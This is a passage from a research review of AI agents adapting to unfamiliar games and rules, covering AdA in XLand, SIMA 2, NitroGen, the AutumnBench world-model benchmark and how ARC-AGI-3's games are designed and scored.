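Bauer and colleagues also tested the effect of coverage by training AdA on pools of 200 million and 25 billion XLand tasks. The larger pool raised its scores on unseen tasks, especially the ones it found hardest, and the larger of the two networks tested gained more. An agent can't memorise 25 billion tasks one by one, so it has to learn procedures that work across them.

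The opposing case is that a generator with a fixed set of parts, or primitives, extends the range of rules an agent can adapt to but still leaves a limit. A production rule removes some objects and creates others, so no number of such rules can reverse the player's controls, for example. In the Spacer Tool task, which is near the limit, AdA did not discover that it could use one object to push another. XLand allows this, but AdA had hardly ever needed to do it. Bauer and colleagues also found that demonstrations by human players could not overcome the limits of AdA's training tasks. More of the same variety eventually helps little. In Bobrin and colleagues' experiments, performance rose quickly up to about 25 training layouts, after which more layouts added less than 3%.

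Developers can add a missing primitive to the generator, but the same question then applies to the next missing one. How much this matters depends on whether the agent will face games with parts that its generator lacks. People have this limit too. They could solve Spacer Tool because they had used tools outside XLand, which is as much an argument for broader experience as it is against the idea of coverage.

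Tests that cross from one generator to another bear on the dispute more directly, and their results are mixed:

- *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) trained an agent with an external memory on 12 Procgen games and tested it on the other four. It reports negative results on Procgen.
- Grigsby and colleagues trained their agent on 45 tabletop tasks for a robot gripper from the Meta-World benchmark. It matched ordinary meta-RL on those but failed on the five held-out tasks. When they instead asked it to reach a hidden target in all 50 environments, it improved over many trials. It could use familiar movements for a new goal, but it did not acquire new skills.
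- Zighem and Vie trained a network only on random artificial MDPs with up to a few dozen states, then tested it on two textbook games. It needed a median of 6 episodes to solve a 5-by-5 GridWorld and 27 for FrozenLake, where the player slips on ice. Q-learning needed 1,205 and 1,014.

The last result is the most encouraging, but the games are not far from the training environments. Both are small grids, and some of the generator's layouts were grid-like. The network receives a table of visits, rewards and observed transitions for every state, so it doesn't have to work out what the states are. Zighem and Vie also chose the number of planning steps after seeing how it affected the network's results on these games. They regard larger state spaces and hidden information as open problems. OmniRL, a transformer trained at large scale on random MDPs, has a similar restriction, since *ICR-RL* (2025)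 notes that it works only in discrete environments.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics on structural change. Agents trained from scratch can learn to experiment with hidden rules of a kind they have trained on, and can sometimes handle parameter values outside the training range. None of these experiments shows such an agent working out a mechanic that its training task generator could not produce.

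A language model starts with far broader experience. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the two loops to a language model, training it over repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing it on others, including Mastermind and mazes. The test games have different dynamics and need different strategies, so a fixed policy from the training games would not work. But the model has probably read about Mastermind, so it could use prior knowledge instead of learning, as in the unaltered Crafter. New, unpublished games avoid this problem, and ARC-AGI-3 keeps a private set of them.

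## Generalist game-playing models in games they were not trained on: SIMA 2 and NitroGen

AdA adapted to new combinations of XLand's rules, but it only played games that XLand's generator could produce. Commercial video games offer more variety because many studios made them, and made them for people. Several groups have each trained a single model to play many of these games, and can then test it on a game they kept out of its training.

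### One set of controls for many games

Commercial games rarely give outside software access to their internal state, so a model meant to play many of them plays as people do, using the picture on the screen and a keyboard and mouse or a gamepad. Because every game then has the same input and output format, one network can train on recordings of all of them. It learns mostly by behaviour cloning, a form of imitation in which it predicts from the picture what the human player pressed next. The developers therefore don't have to define a reward for each game.

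A held-out commercial game is a realistic test because the model is in the same position as someone who has just bought a new game. But the graphics, menus, controls and rules all change at once, whereas each test in KAGE-Bench changed only one visual feature. If the model fails, the cause could be the art style, an unfamiliar key or a new mechanic. Success is also hard to interpret. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that it may come from skills that many games share, such as navigation, rather than from reasoning about unfamiliar rules.

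### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

SIMA 2 is a DeepMind agent that follows instructions such as "Craft a stone axe" in 3D worlds. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games (Valheim, Satisfactory, Goat Simulator 3, Wobbly Life, No Man's Sky, Hydroneer and Space Engineers).

SIMA 2 is a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast model from DeepMind's Gemini family. It receives recent video frames, the instruction and its own earlier text. It writes text that can include reasoning, a reply to the user, and commands that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human players, mixing in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where software could check whether the agent had succeeded.

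Gemini gives SIMA 2 knowledge of language, images and the world, but in 2025 Gemini could barely control a game without training on gameplay. Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the environments SIMA 2 was trained in, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. In the same environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players.

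The team then froze SIMA 2's weights and tested it on two games it had not trained on: ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, the agent attempted 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each from 15 different starting conditions. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both games. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right next to it. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 tasks (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider), while SIMA 2 completed 26. SIMA 2 did not necessarily complete those 26 from every starting condition, so it may have succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts.

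For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two, and gave them written notes on the controls and main mechanics. On their first attempts, these players completed about 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and about 19% of 16 MineDojo tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent's initial ability is approaching that of a human newcomer, but cautions against a direct comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly.

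The team counted only first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. This avoids the problem in the HackAtari study, where people could practise and the agents could not. But the scores indicate only how well people and SIMA 2 start in a new game, not how quickly they improve, which is the ability that matters most for adaptation.

### A suction device and generated worlds

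The team also gave SIMA 2 instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player clears slime with a handheld suction device. None of the training games had this device. SIMA 2 read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. It used a new mechanic correctly, but a person had chosen the goal and the game had labelled the action. Interpreting a prompt is easier than discovering by experiment what an unlabelled object does. The demonstration also did not include a success rate.

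In another set of trials, SIMA 2 entered worlds created by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates an interactive environment from a text description or an image. The agent found its way to named objects and places in photorealistic cities and landscapes, although it had trained only in games and research environments. No guide to these worlds could have existed, because Genie 3 had only just generated them. But the tasks mostly involved navigation, so they tested familiar movements in new scenery. (In October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, introduced a successor to Genie 3. The SIMA 2 trials used the older model.)

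### What SIMA 2 gained from practice

The team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. Gemini proposed a task, SIMA 2 attempted it, and Gemini scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the process. The gains therefore come from further training in the new game and are separate from the zero-shot results.

On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, SIMA 2 at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. However, it had practised these same tasks, and Gemini provided both the training scores and the final ones. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect what Gemini rewards, although the team had calibrated Gemini's scoring against human preferences.

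A different test gives better evidence that the agent learned something new. ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it at first. Gemini set tasks that targeted such weaknesses, and the agent learned to use the menu. When people then told it to advance through the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

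In Genie 3, the agent practised in urban worlds, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Its learning therefore transferred to new places, but again mainly in navigation.

### NitroGen: learning from videos of button presses

Paying people to record their play is expensive. The internet has a huge supply of gameplay videos, but most of them don't show which buttons the player pressed. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, used an exception. Some players, originally mostly speedrunners, display a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. The team, led by NVIDIA, collected 71,000 hours of such videos and recovered the actions in four steps:

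1. Software compared 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of controllers to locate the gamepad.
2. A neural network read the buttons and joystick positions from pairs of consecutive frames. It had trained on eight million artificial frames with known inputs.
3. The team discarded stretches in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because a model trained on them did nothing too often.
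4. They covered the gamepad in the remaining videos. Otherwise the model could have learned to read the buttons from the display, a shortcut that would be useless in real play.

The network identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, and its joystick readings were somewhat less accurate. The final dataset contains 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games.

NitroGen takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. It can't follow instructions and has no memory of its earlier actions. It therefore couldn't determine which direction each control moves in the corridor example, and any adaptation has to come from further training.

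Magne and colleagues first tested a model trained on the whole dataset. Without fine-tuning, it completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games. This shows that one network can play many kinds of game, but they had not excluded any game from the training data.

To test transfer, they trained NitroGen on everything except one game, then fine-tuned it on a limited number of recordings of that game. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computation. They did this for two games. The pretrained model completed on average 10% more tasks than the other network in a roguelike seen from above at an angle, and 25% more in a 3D action role-playing game. With 30 hours of recordings of the role-playing game, the gain depended on the kind of task:

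| Task | Gain from pretraining | Example: if the network trained from scratch completed 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | 52% | 61% |
| Navigation | 25% | 50% |
| Specific to the game | 5% | 42% |

The gains are relative, as the hypothetical figures in the last column illustrate. These gains measure NitroGen's head start in learning an unseen game, not how well it plays the game immediately. According to the January 2026 abstract, the model "transfers effectively to unseen games"; the abstract of the conference version, published later that year, adds "when fine-tuned". Farebrother and colleagues' Freeway agents had a similar head start when they trained in a busier mode.

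The most useful result here is that pretraining helped more with fighting and moving around than with mechanics specific to the new game, where it helped very little. Fighting and moving around work in much the same way across action role-playing games, which make up over a third of the dataset's hours. The evidence is limited, since this breakdown covers one game and the benchmark has only about three tasks per game.

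*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that predict a game's next frame. Training on more games made the models better at learning new ones, but it did not let them predict new games straight away. The researchers trained models on between 2 and 20 games and tested them on five others. Before any training on the new games, no model predicted more than 3% of frames exactly. After training on 1,000 steps of human play from those games, the model that started with two games predicted 26.8% correctly, and the one that started with 20 predicted 35.3%.

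### Later systems in 2026

In August 2026, SIMA 2 was still the agent that DeepMind presented as its generalist player, in Moufarek and Bolton (2026), *From Atari to EVE Online*. Luo and colleagues' survey, published in September, covers several newer systems from other groups. Three of them have results on tasks or games outside their training:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gamer | Two held-out side quests in Honkai: Star Rail, a game it trained on | Milestone success rose from 34.4% to 80.0% and from 47.9% to 83.6% over the later stages of training |
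| Game2Player | GameWorld, a separate benchmark of browser games | Training on adapted web games raised progress from 30.0% to 53.1% |
| A small model trained to copy rule-based players of two or three browser games | The first task in each of two unseen browser games | It succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with at most 19 and 12 for other methods |

Luo and colleagues note that Gamer's result concerns new tasks in a familiar game. The small model's result involves unseen games, but its advantage was less consistent in longer play. On a second task, which could not be finished within the 100-step limit, it got much further than the best alternative in Doodle Jump (39.4% against 24.3%) but fell slightly short of it in GeoDash (58.0% against 59.6%).

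General-purpose models have improved a lot since DeepMind's 2025 tests of Gemini, but speed still limits them. In a test described in the survey, GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of 100 computer-generated minigames when each game paused while the model computed its next move, but only 9% when the game kept running. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, called real-time play from screen images alone "hard mode", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. A model can therefore score low in a commercial game because it reacts too late, even if it interpreted the rules correctly.

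### What carries over to a new game

Commercial games have a lot in common. In many 3D games, the mouse turns the camera, things fall when dropped, and axes cut down trees. ASKA shares resource gathering, crafting, building and combat with the games SIMA 2 trained on. Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent, *SIMA 2* (2025), gives the example of the agent applying what it learned about "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another. This transfer is useful, but it works because the two activities are alike.

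Luo and colleagues summarise the best evidence on what transfers, an experiment with 120 training configurations. Early in training, models improved across a wide range of games, apparently because they were learning to use the shared interface. Later, they improved only on the training games and closely related ones. Adding more varied games to the training helped with related worlds but only a little with distant ones.

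In Coinlive's *Google DeepMind Pushes Further Into Virtual Intelligence With SIMA 2*, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta says that SIMA 2's success across many games is unsurprising because most of them use similar keyboard and mouse controls. He doubts that it could handle a game with "weird input". Researchers can't rewrite a commercial game's rules, but they could test this fairly easily by placing software between the agent and the game to swap the effects of some keys. The game would look the same, so a failure to recover would be much easier to interpret.

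A model can also have information about a game it has never played. Much has been written about Minecraft, and the SIMA Team chose it partly to see how far the agent could rely on Gemini's existing knowledge. They chose ASKA because it was recent, but an early version had been on public sale since June 2024, over a year before they announced SIMA 2, so Gemini could have been trained on guides or videos about it. SIMA 1 had a related problem because its developers had trained its image-processing networks on pictures from some of the test games.

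Renaming a game's terms can reveal whether a model relies on prior knowledge of the game. The benchmark SpireBench consistently renames every term in the card game Slay the Spire, and its results showed that part of the models' performance depended on such knowledge. Renaming can't hide a familiar structure, however, so newly made games control for prior knowledge more thoroughly.

SIMA 2 and NitroGen therefore succeeded mostly with familiar mechanics in new scenery, such as gathering wood in ASKA, walking through Genie 3's landscapes, or fighting in another role-playing game. The results on new mechanics are fewer and weaker. SIMA 2 used the suction device after reading instructions, it learned ASKA's crafting menu only through extra training, and NitroGen gained 5% on game-specific tasks. DeepMind may soon have a more direct test through a partnership that includes EVE Frontier, an online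 space game whose rules can change during play. Moufarek and Bolton describe the partnership but do not yet report results from it.

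## AutumnBench: testing what an agent has learned about an unknown world

An agent's score in an unfamiliar game is only loosely related to how well it understands the game, because the score tests its knowledge of the dynamics only where that knowledge affects the reward. An agent can score well by relying on habits that usually work, as the Pong agents did by following the opponent's paddle. It can also model part of the game incorrectly and lose little reward, as DreamerV2 did with the safe lava in NovGrid.

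In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct test, a protocol called WorldTest. An agent first explores an unfamiliar environment without any reward, and only then receives a specific task there. AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, which both people and language models can play. An expanded version of the paper, with more models, appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*.

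### Exploring before the task is known

WorldTest has two phases. In the interaction phase, the agent has no goal. It can act freely, reset the environment to its initial state any number of times, and choose when to stop. In the test phase, it gets an explicit goal in an environment derived from the first one.

Some earlier benchmarks also let the agent explore without rewards first, but they then tested it in the same environment. Others required a particular kind of output, such as a prediction of the next frame or a diagram of causes. That rules out people and any other player whose knowledge doesn't come in that form. WorldTest scores only behaviour, so it can compare a person with a language model or a planning program.

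The base environment is a POMDP without a reward function, *M* = (*S*, *A*, *O*, *T*, Ω). Here *O* is the set of possible observations and Ω is the function that generates them. Each type of task is a function τ that turns the base environment into a test:

τ(*M*, *ξ*) = (*M′*, *R*, *H*)

*ξ* specifies one question, which the protocol draws from a probability distribution. *M′* is the derived environment, which may differ from *M* in its states, actions, observations or dynamics. *R* converts the record of observations and actions during the test into a score, and *H* is the number of steps in the test.

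Before exploring, the agent learns τ but not *ξ*. It might know that one rule will change, which actions it will have and how the scoring works, but not which rule will change or when. It therefore can't prepare an answer in advance, but it can tailor its exploration to the type of task. An agent that expects a planning task can concentrate on the things it controls and ignore the rest. WorldTest would be a stricter test of general understanding if agents found out the type of task only after exploring.

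### The 43 worlds

Most of the worlds have 16 by 16 cells, and the rest range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. None has more than about five types of object. The player can press one of four arrow keys, click a cell, or do nothing for one step (a no-op). In 25 of the worlds, things visibly happen even when the player does nothing. In 17, chance affects what happens, so the same action in the same state can have different results.

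Fifteen worlds imitate physical processes such as plant growth, 14 resemble board games or puzzles, and six resemble Atari games. A world can belong to several groups. Warrier and colleagues designed the worlds to meet Ying and colleagues' criteria for novel games. But one is based on Nim, a well-known strategy game, so general knowledge may help a model in some of the worlds.

The worlds are short programs in a language called Autumn. Many of the rules are "on" clauses, which pair a condition with an effect. For example, one clause moves an object left when the player presses the left key. This structure makes it easy to change a single rule and to count how many rules a player has seen in action.

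### One world, three tasks

Warrier and colleagues illustrate Autumn with a treasure hunt on a 5-by-5 grid. The player moves a grey probe with the arrow keys. Some treasures are visible as gold cells, while others look like the black background until the player clicks on them. A blue bar in the top row shows the reading of a noisy sensor:

reading = (squared distance from the probe to the nearest treasure) + (−1, 0 or 1 at random)

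The bar gets longer as the reading rises, and a reading of −1 leaves it empty. Nobody explains any of this to the player. Each AutumnBench world has three tasks, one of each type, for a total of 129. In the treasure hunt, the three tasks could look like this.

In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording in which a mask hides part of the later frames. It then chooses from six options what the hidden area contains in the last frame, scoring 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the probe moves onto a black cell, the bar goes empty for a step, and the probe moves away. The mask then covers the black cell, and the recorded player clicks on it. The bar is empty only when the distance is zero, so there was a treasure under the probe, and the click has turned it gold.

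In change detection, the agent plays a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and has to name the step at which it changed. Suppose all the treasures are visible and the probe is right next to one. The squared distance is 1, so under the original rules the reading can be 0, 1 or 2. A reading of 4 would show that the sensor now works differently. Similarly, AutumnBench defines the time of the change, *t\**, as the first step at which the agent's observations become impossible under the original rules.

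If the agent names step *t*, its score is:

- 0 if *t* is more than one step before *t\**;
- 1 if *t* is *t\** or the step before it;
- 1.377 / (1 − *x* e^(−*x*)) − 1.178 if *t* is later, where *x* = *t*/*t\**.

If the change happens at step 20, an agent scores 0.89 for naming step 30, 0.71 for step 40, and 0.25 for step 100. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer.

In planning, the agent sees a target picture of part of the grid and has to make the real grid match it, this time without resets. The target might show the bottom row with a gold cell in the left corner and the probe in the right corner. A player who knows the rules clicks the left corner to reveal the treasure there, then steers the probe to the right corner. Reaching the target scores 1 and failing scores 0.

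Only the change detection task alters the dynamics. The planning task and the masked recording both use the world that the agent explored. AutumnBench therefore mostly measures how well an agent learns unknown rules. Change detection also measures whether the agent notices when a rule no longer holds. It doesn't measure whether the agent recovers from the change, which NovGrid does.

### How people and models scored

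Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online. Each person worked on five problems of one type, so about 20 people attempted each problem. The researchers first tested five language models from 2025, then added Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Each model attempted each problem once. The models received no training on the worlds, so they could learn only in context.

| Player | Masked-frame prediction | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
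|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

The human score was 90.2%, and people outscored the original five models on every type of task. For each problem, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of the 20 or so human scores, so the result doesn't describe an average participant. On a task scored 1 or 0, people get full marks if five out of 20 succeed. Twenty people guessing blindly would get full marks on about 23% of the masked-frame problems, compared with 17% for a single guess. The researchers wanted to represent an engaged person, and low scores from online participants often reflect a lack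 of effort. That's a reasonable aim, but the models had no similar allowance for bad runs, so the published gap is probably larger than the gap between a typical participant and a model.

The models from 2025 still did badly compared with random play. A program that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the planning target about 40% of the time, more often than any of the models, although it may have had many more steps than they did. It also triggered the rule change in 80% of cases on average. If it had then named its last step as the time of the change, it would have scored at least 16% on change detection (0.8 × 0.2), a higher score than three of the models got. Those three models probably lost many points by reporting changes too early.

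Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than the earlier models at masked-frame prediction and planning, but no better at change detection. In 12 worlds, every model scored zero on all three tasks.

Newer models may well do better, but there appear to be no published AutumnBench scores for them. The closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which also tests exploration and modelling, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents reports that a system built on Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. The AutumnBench gap is therefore a finding about models up to early 2026.

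Warrier and colleagues also asked whether more computation helps. They ordered the five original models by cost per problem, from Gemini 2.5 Flash up to o3. The average score rose with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18, and they concluded that the models have limitations that more computation can't overcome. This is weak evidence, because they compared different models at different prices. A better test would let one model think for longer. Many of the 18 worlds were also very easy or very hard, which left little room for a trend.

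### Resets and belief updating

Warrier and colleagues argue that the gap arose because the models explored badly and failed to revise their beliefs when new evidence contradicted them.

The evidence about exploration comes mainly from resets. People reset at least once in every world. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds, and the other models never reset in three to eight. After a reset, people also tended to repeat what they had done just before it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. One would expect the higher similarity from a careful experimenter, who repeats a procedure with one small variation to isolate its effect.

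People's actions also became more focused as they explored. The researchers measured this with normalised perplexity, (2^*H* − 1) / (*K* − 1), where *H* is the entropy of the player's recent actions in bits and *K* is the number of different actions among them. It equals 1 if the player uses four keys equally often, and about 0.27 if one key accounts for 85% of the presses and the other three for 5% each. People had lower values than the models, both on average and at the end. The researchers interpret this as a sign of learning, although a player stuck in a habit would also have a low value.

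The evidence on belief updating comes from notes that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in a world with a single blue cell. During exploration, the model pressed the right key and the cell moved left. After a few more presses, it concluded that the left key moves the cell right and the other three keys move it left. In the test recording, however, the cell moved while the recorded player did nothing, so the keys may never have had any effect. The model could have checked this by waiting for a few steps, but its exploration notes don't mention doing so.

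The model noted that the cell was now moving differently, but it never dropped its rules about the keys. When it chose its answer, it expected to find blue cells where the recorded player had clicked, although they had since moved. It had also concluded during exploration that clicks do nothing, but it gave up this belief when new blue cells appeared in the recording. This one set of notes is weak evidence for a general claim, though similar failures occur in later models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how both models abandoned correct hypotheses and held on to wrong ones.

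### Was exploration the main problem?

The models missed more of the rules than people did during exploration, but not nearly enough for poor exploration to be the main reason they failed. People triggered 92.5% of the "on" clauses at least once, and the five original models triggered between 69% and 83%. Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 82.5%, but its overall score was only 25.6%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the clauses, but the correlations were modest, at 0.29 to 0.40.

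Reset habits don't predict which model did best either. The model o3 used resets the least systematically of all, and Claude Sonnet 4 went without them in the most worlds, yet these two scored highest among the original five models. A defender of the explanation could reply that seeing a rule operate once isn't the same as understanding it, particularly when several things happen at once.

A perfect world model is also of limited use to an agent that reasons poorly with it. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that could run each world's actual program, and it did worse than people on all three types of task. They describe it as an upper limit for masked-frame prediction and change detection by systems that predict the next state, but its methods were crude. For masked frames, for instance, it simulated the recorded actions without using what the visible parts of the recording revealed about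 chance events.

Language models have a similar difficulty. GPT-4 recovered only part of its lost performance in Mars when the researchers told it the new rules. When Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the card game Earthborne Rangers, a detailed strategy guide helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives.

### Interface, text and memory

People and models also played under different conditions. People saw a coloured grid that advanced by itself three to eight times a second, so whenever they paused, they saw what happens when nobody acts. A model had to use a turn on a no-op to learn the same thing. By one count of distinct actions, resets and no-ops each made up 12.5% of people's actions, while the two together made up less than 7% of each model's actions. The no-op part of this comparison means little, because the software entered no-ops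 for people automatically. The comparison of sequences before and after a reset also counted these automatic no-ops as ordinary actions, which may have made people's resets look more systematic than they were.

People also completed an interactive tutorial, while the models received written prompts that told them to interact with the world "efficiently and effectively". A model could reasonably have taken this as a reason to avoid resets and waiting. Warrier and colleagues tried three other prompts in eight of the worlds and describe the differences as modest, but Claude Sonnet 4's average score ranged from 6% to 26% depending on the prompt. Some of this variation is chance, because there were so few problems. No prompt brought any model close to the human score.

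All four prompts presented the grid as text. A 16-by-16 frame was a list of 256 colour names, and the model had to compare two such lists to see that something had moved. This may have contributed to the failure in the world with the blue cell. Claude Sonnet 4 described a change from position (7, 7) to (6, 7) as a move to the left during exploration, but as a move upwards during the test. It had apparently confused rows with columns, which is an error in reading the grid rather than in revising beliefs. AutumnBench can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers didn't test the models with pictures. Text is evidently not a barrier for every system, since the one that Strands Agents tested on ARC-AGI-3 used no screenshots, but that system wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, and a script can compare two frames without error.

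Another difference is that the software discarded the models' earlier reasoning, although they received the full record of observations and actions at every step and could keep notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on that benchmark's public games when the software discarded its reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest part of long histories. The score rose to 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead. AutumnBench did not delete any history, so only the loss of reasoning could have had a similar effect there. Most of the models had enough space for more text. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, used an average of 1.3% of the text it could take in at once.

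Discarded reasoning is the only one of these causes with experimental support, though OpenAI changed two settings together and used a different benchmark. The evidence for exploration and belief updating consists of correlations and models' notes, and Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention could show whether resets cause better learning. One such experiment would give a model the complete record of a successful person's exploration before the usual test. If its score rose close to the human level, poor exploration would be the main cause of the gap, but if it barely changed, the cause would have to be how the model reads, remembers or uses what it has seen.

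## ARC-AGI-3: how the benchmark is built and scored

ARC-AGI-3 players have to work out the goal as well as the rules, whereas AutumnBench players know what type of task to expect. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its two predecessors consisted of static puzzles, in which the solver uses a few pairs of coloured grids to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then applies the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of 135 small games.

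### What a player meets

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. After each action, the player sees the next frame, or a short series of frames if something moves across the screen. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, so a slow model isn't at a disadvantage, unlike in most commercial games.

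All the games share one set of controls. According to ARC Prize's documentation, it includes four actions that roughly correspond to directions, a fifth whose effect depends on the game (it might rotate or attach something), a click on any cell, and an undo. Each game uses some of these. Players can try the available actions but aren't told what they do or which of the 4,096 cells respond to a click. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that players can also restart a level, which counts as an action.

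The instructions are just as sparse. The prompt for models in the official test begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explains how to reply.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes two of the public games. In ls20, the player moves around a map and must take a symbol through several transformations before bringing it to a matching object. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches a certain height. Players have to discover these rules and goals for themselves.

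The public games have 6 to 10 levels each, and *Schema* (2026) gives the total as 183. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists 354 mechanisms in these games. Players need 320 of them to finish, or about 13 per game. In BP35, for example, clicking a green support removes it, and gravity sometimes pulls the player upwards.

New levels add mechanics, which is a structural change, or combine familiar ones in new ways, which is a surface change. The designers want later levels to build on what players learned in earlier ones, so that knowledge should normally remain valid. ARC-AGI-3 therefore mainly tests whether an agent can learn unknown rules and keep extending its world model. It is a weaker test of whether the agent would notice that a familiar rule had stopped working, which NovGrid and AutumnBench's change detection task test.

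### Rules for designing a game

The foundation set up its own game studio, which produced 414 candidate games. The designers could assume only that players had "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic expectations about the world. Players may need to understand that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games don't contain letters, numbers or recognisable pictures of things like keys, or rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". The public knows each game only by a four-character code, because its full name might give away the goal.

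Each game must have several mechanics. The designers rejected games that repeat one mechanic in bigger levels, because a player who understood the first level would have nothing left to discover. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial. In later levels, the difficulty should come from combining mechanics, and a newcomer should be able to finish the whole game in about 20 minutes.

These rules make the results easier to interpret than results from Minecraft or ASKA, because a model's score doesn't depend on whether it has read a guide to the game or knows what an axe is for.

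Prior knowledge still plays some part. Liu and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In 37 of 144 successful plays, the player compared something to knowledge from outside the game, and successful language models did so about as often. One model compared LF52 to peg solitaire, and another interpreted FT09 as a version of the puzzle Lights Out. Such comparisons can mislead, as when a BP35 player mistook an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games. People correctly recognised 4% of the mechanics before seeing them in action, and the models 7% to 11%, depending on the model and its harness. People and models therefore needed evidence from play to work out most of the mechanics, but some were more familiar than the design rules suggest.

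### Checks for duplicates and lucky wins

The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. As a practical test, they asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solving programs placed end to end. If |*P*| is the length of a program, two games *A* and *B* are probably too similar when

|*P_AB*| ≤ ½ (|*P_A*| + |*P_B*|)

If two games have separate solvers of 300 and 200 lines, they fail the test when a single program of 250 lines or fewer can solve both. That program would also solve the first game, so the 300-line solver couldn't have been the shortest possible. When both solvers are as short as possible, games with solvers of different lengths therefore always pass. Games with solvers of equal length fail only if solving the second game takes no extra code.

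Real solvers are longer than necessary, which makes the test somewhat stricter in practice, but it mainly detects near-duplicates. Two games with 300-line solvers could share half their code and still pass, because a single program that solves both would need 450 lines. Passing is therefore weak evidence that learning one game doesn't help a player with the other.

Other checks guard against lucky wins, which were a problem in the 2025 preview. The agent that won the preview competition learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those, a more efficient form of random search. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat this way.

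For the full benchmark, software plays each game at random for up to a million steps, and it must not beat any level after the tutorial. Other software maps the states a player can reach in a level and estimates the probability that random play wins, which should be at most 1 in 10,000. The first level of ls20 exceeds this limit, at 1 in 355, so the designers evidently don't apply it strictly to tutorials, where they accept an occasional lucky win.

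The checks make blind search less useful but don't rule out systematic search, because an agent that remembers which states it has visited can search much more efficiently than a random player. To discourage systematic search, the benchmark relies on its scoring, which penalises wasted actions.

### Public and private games

The foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test models that run on their developers' servers, which creates a small risk that the games will leak. It uses the other 55, which are fully private, for a prize competition, and only a few partners have access to them.

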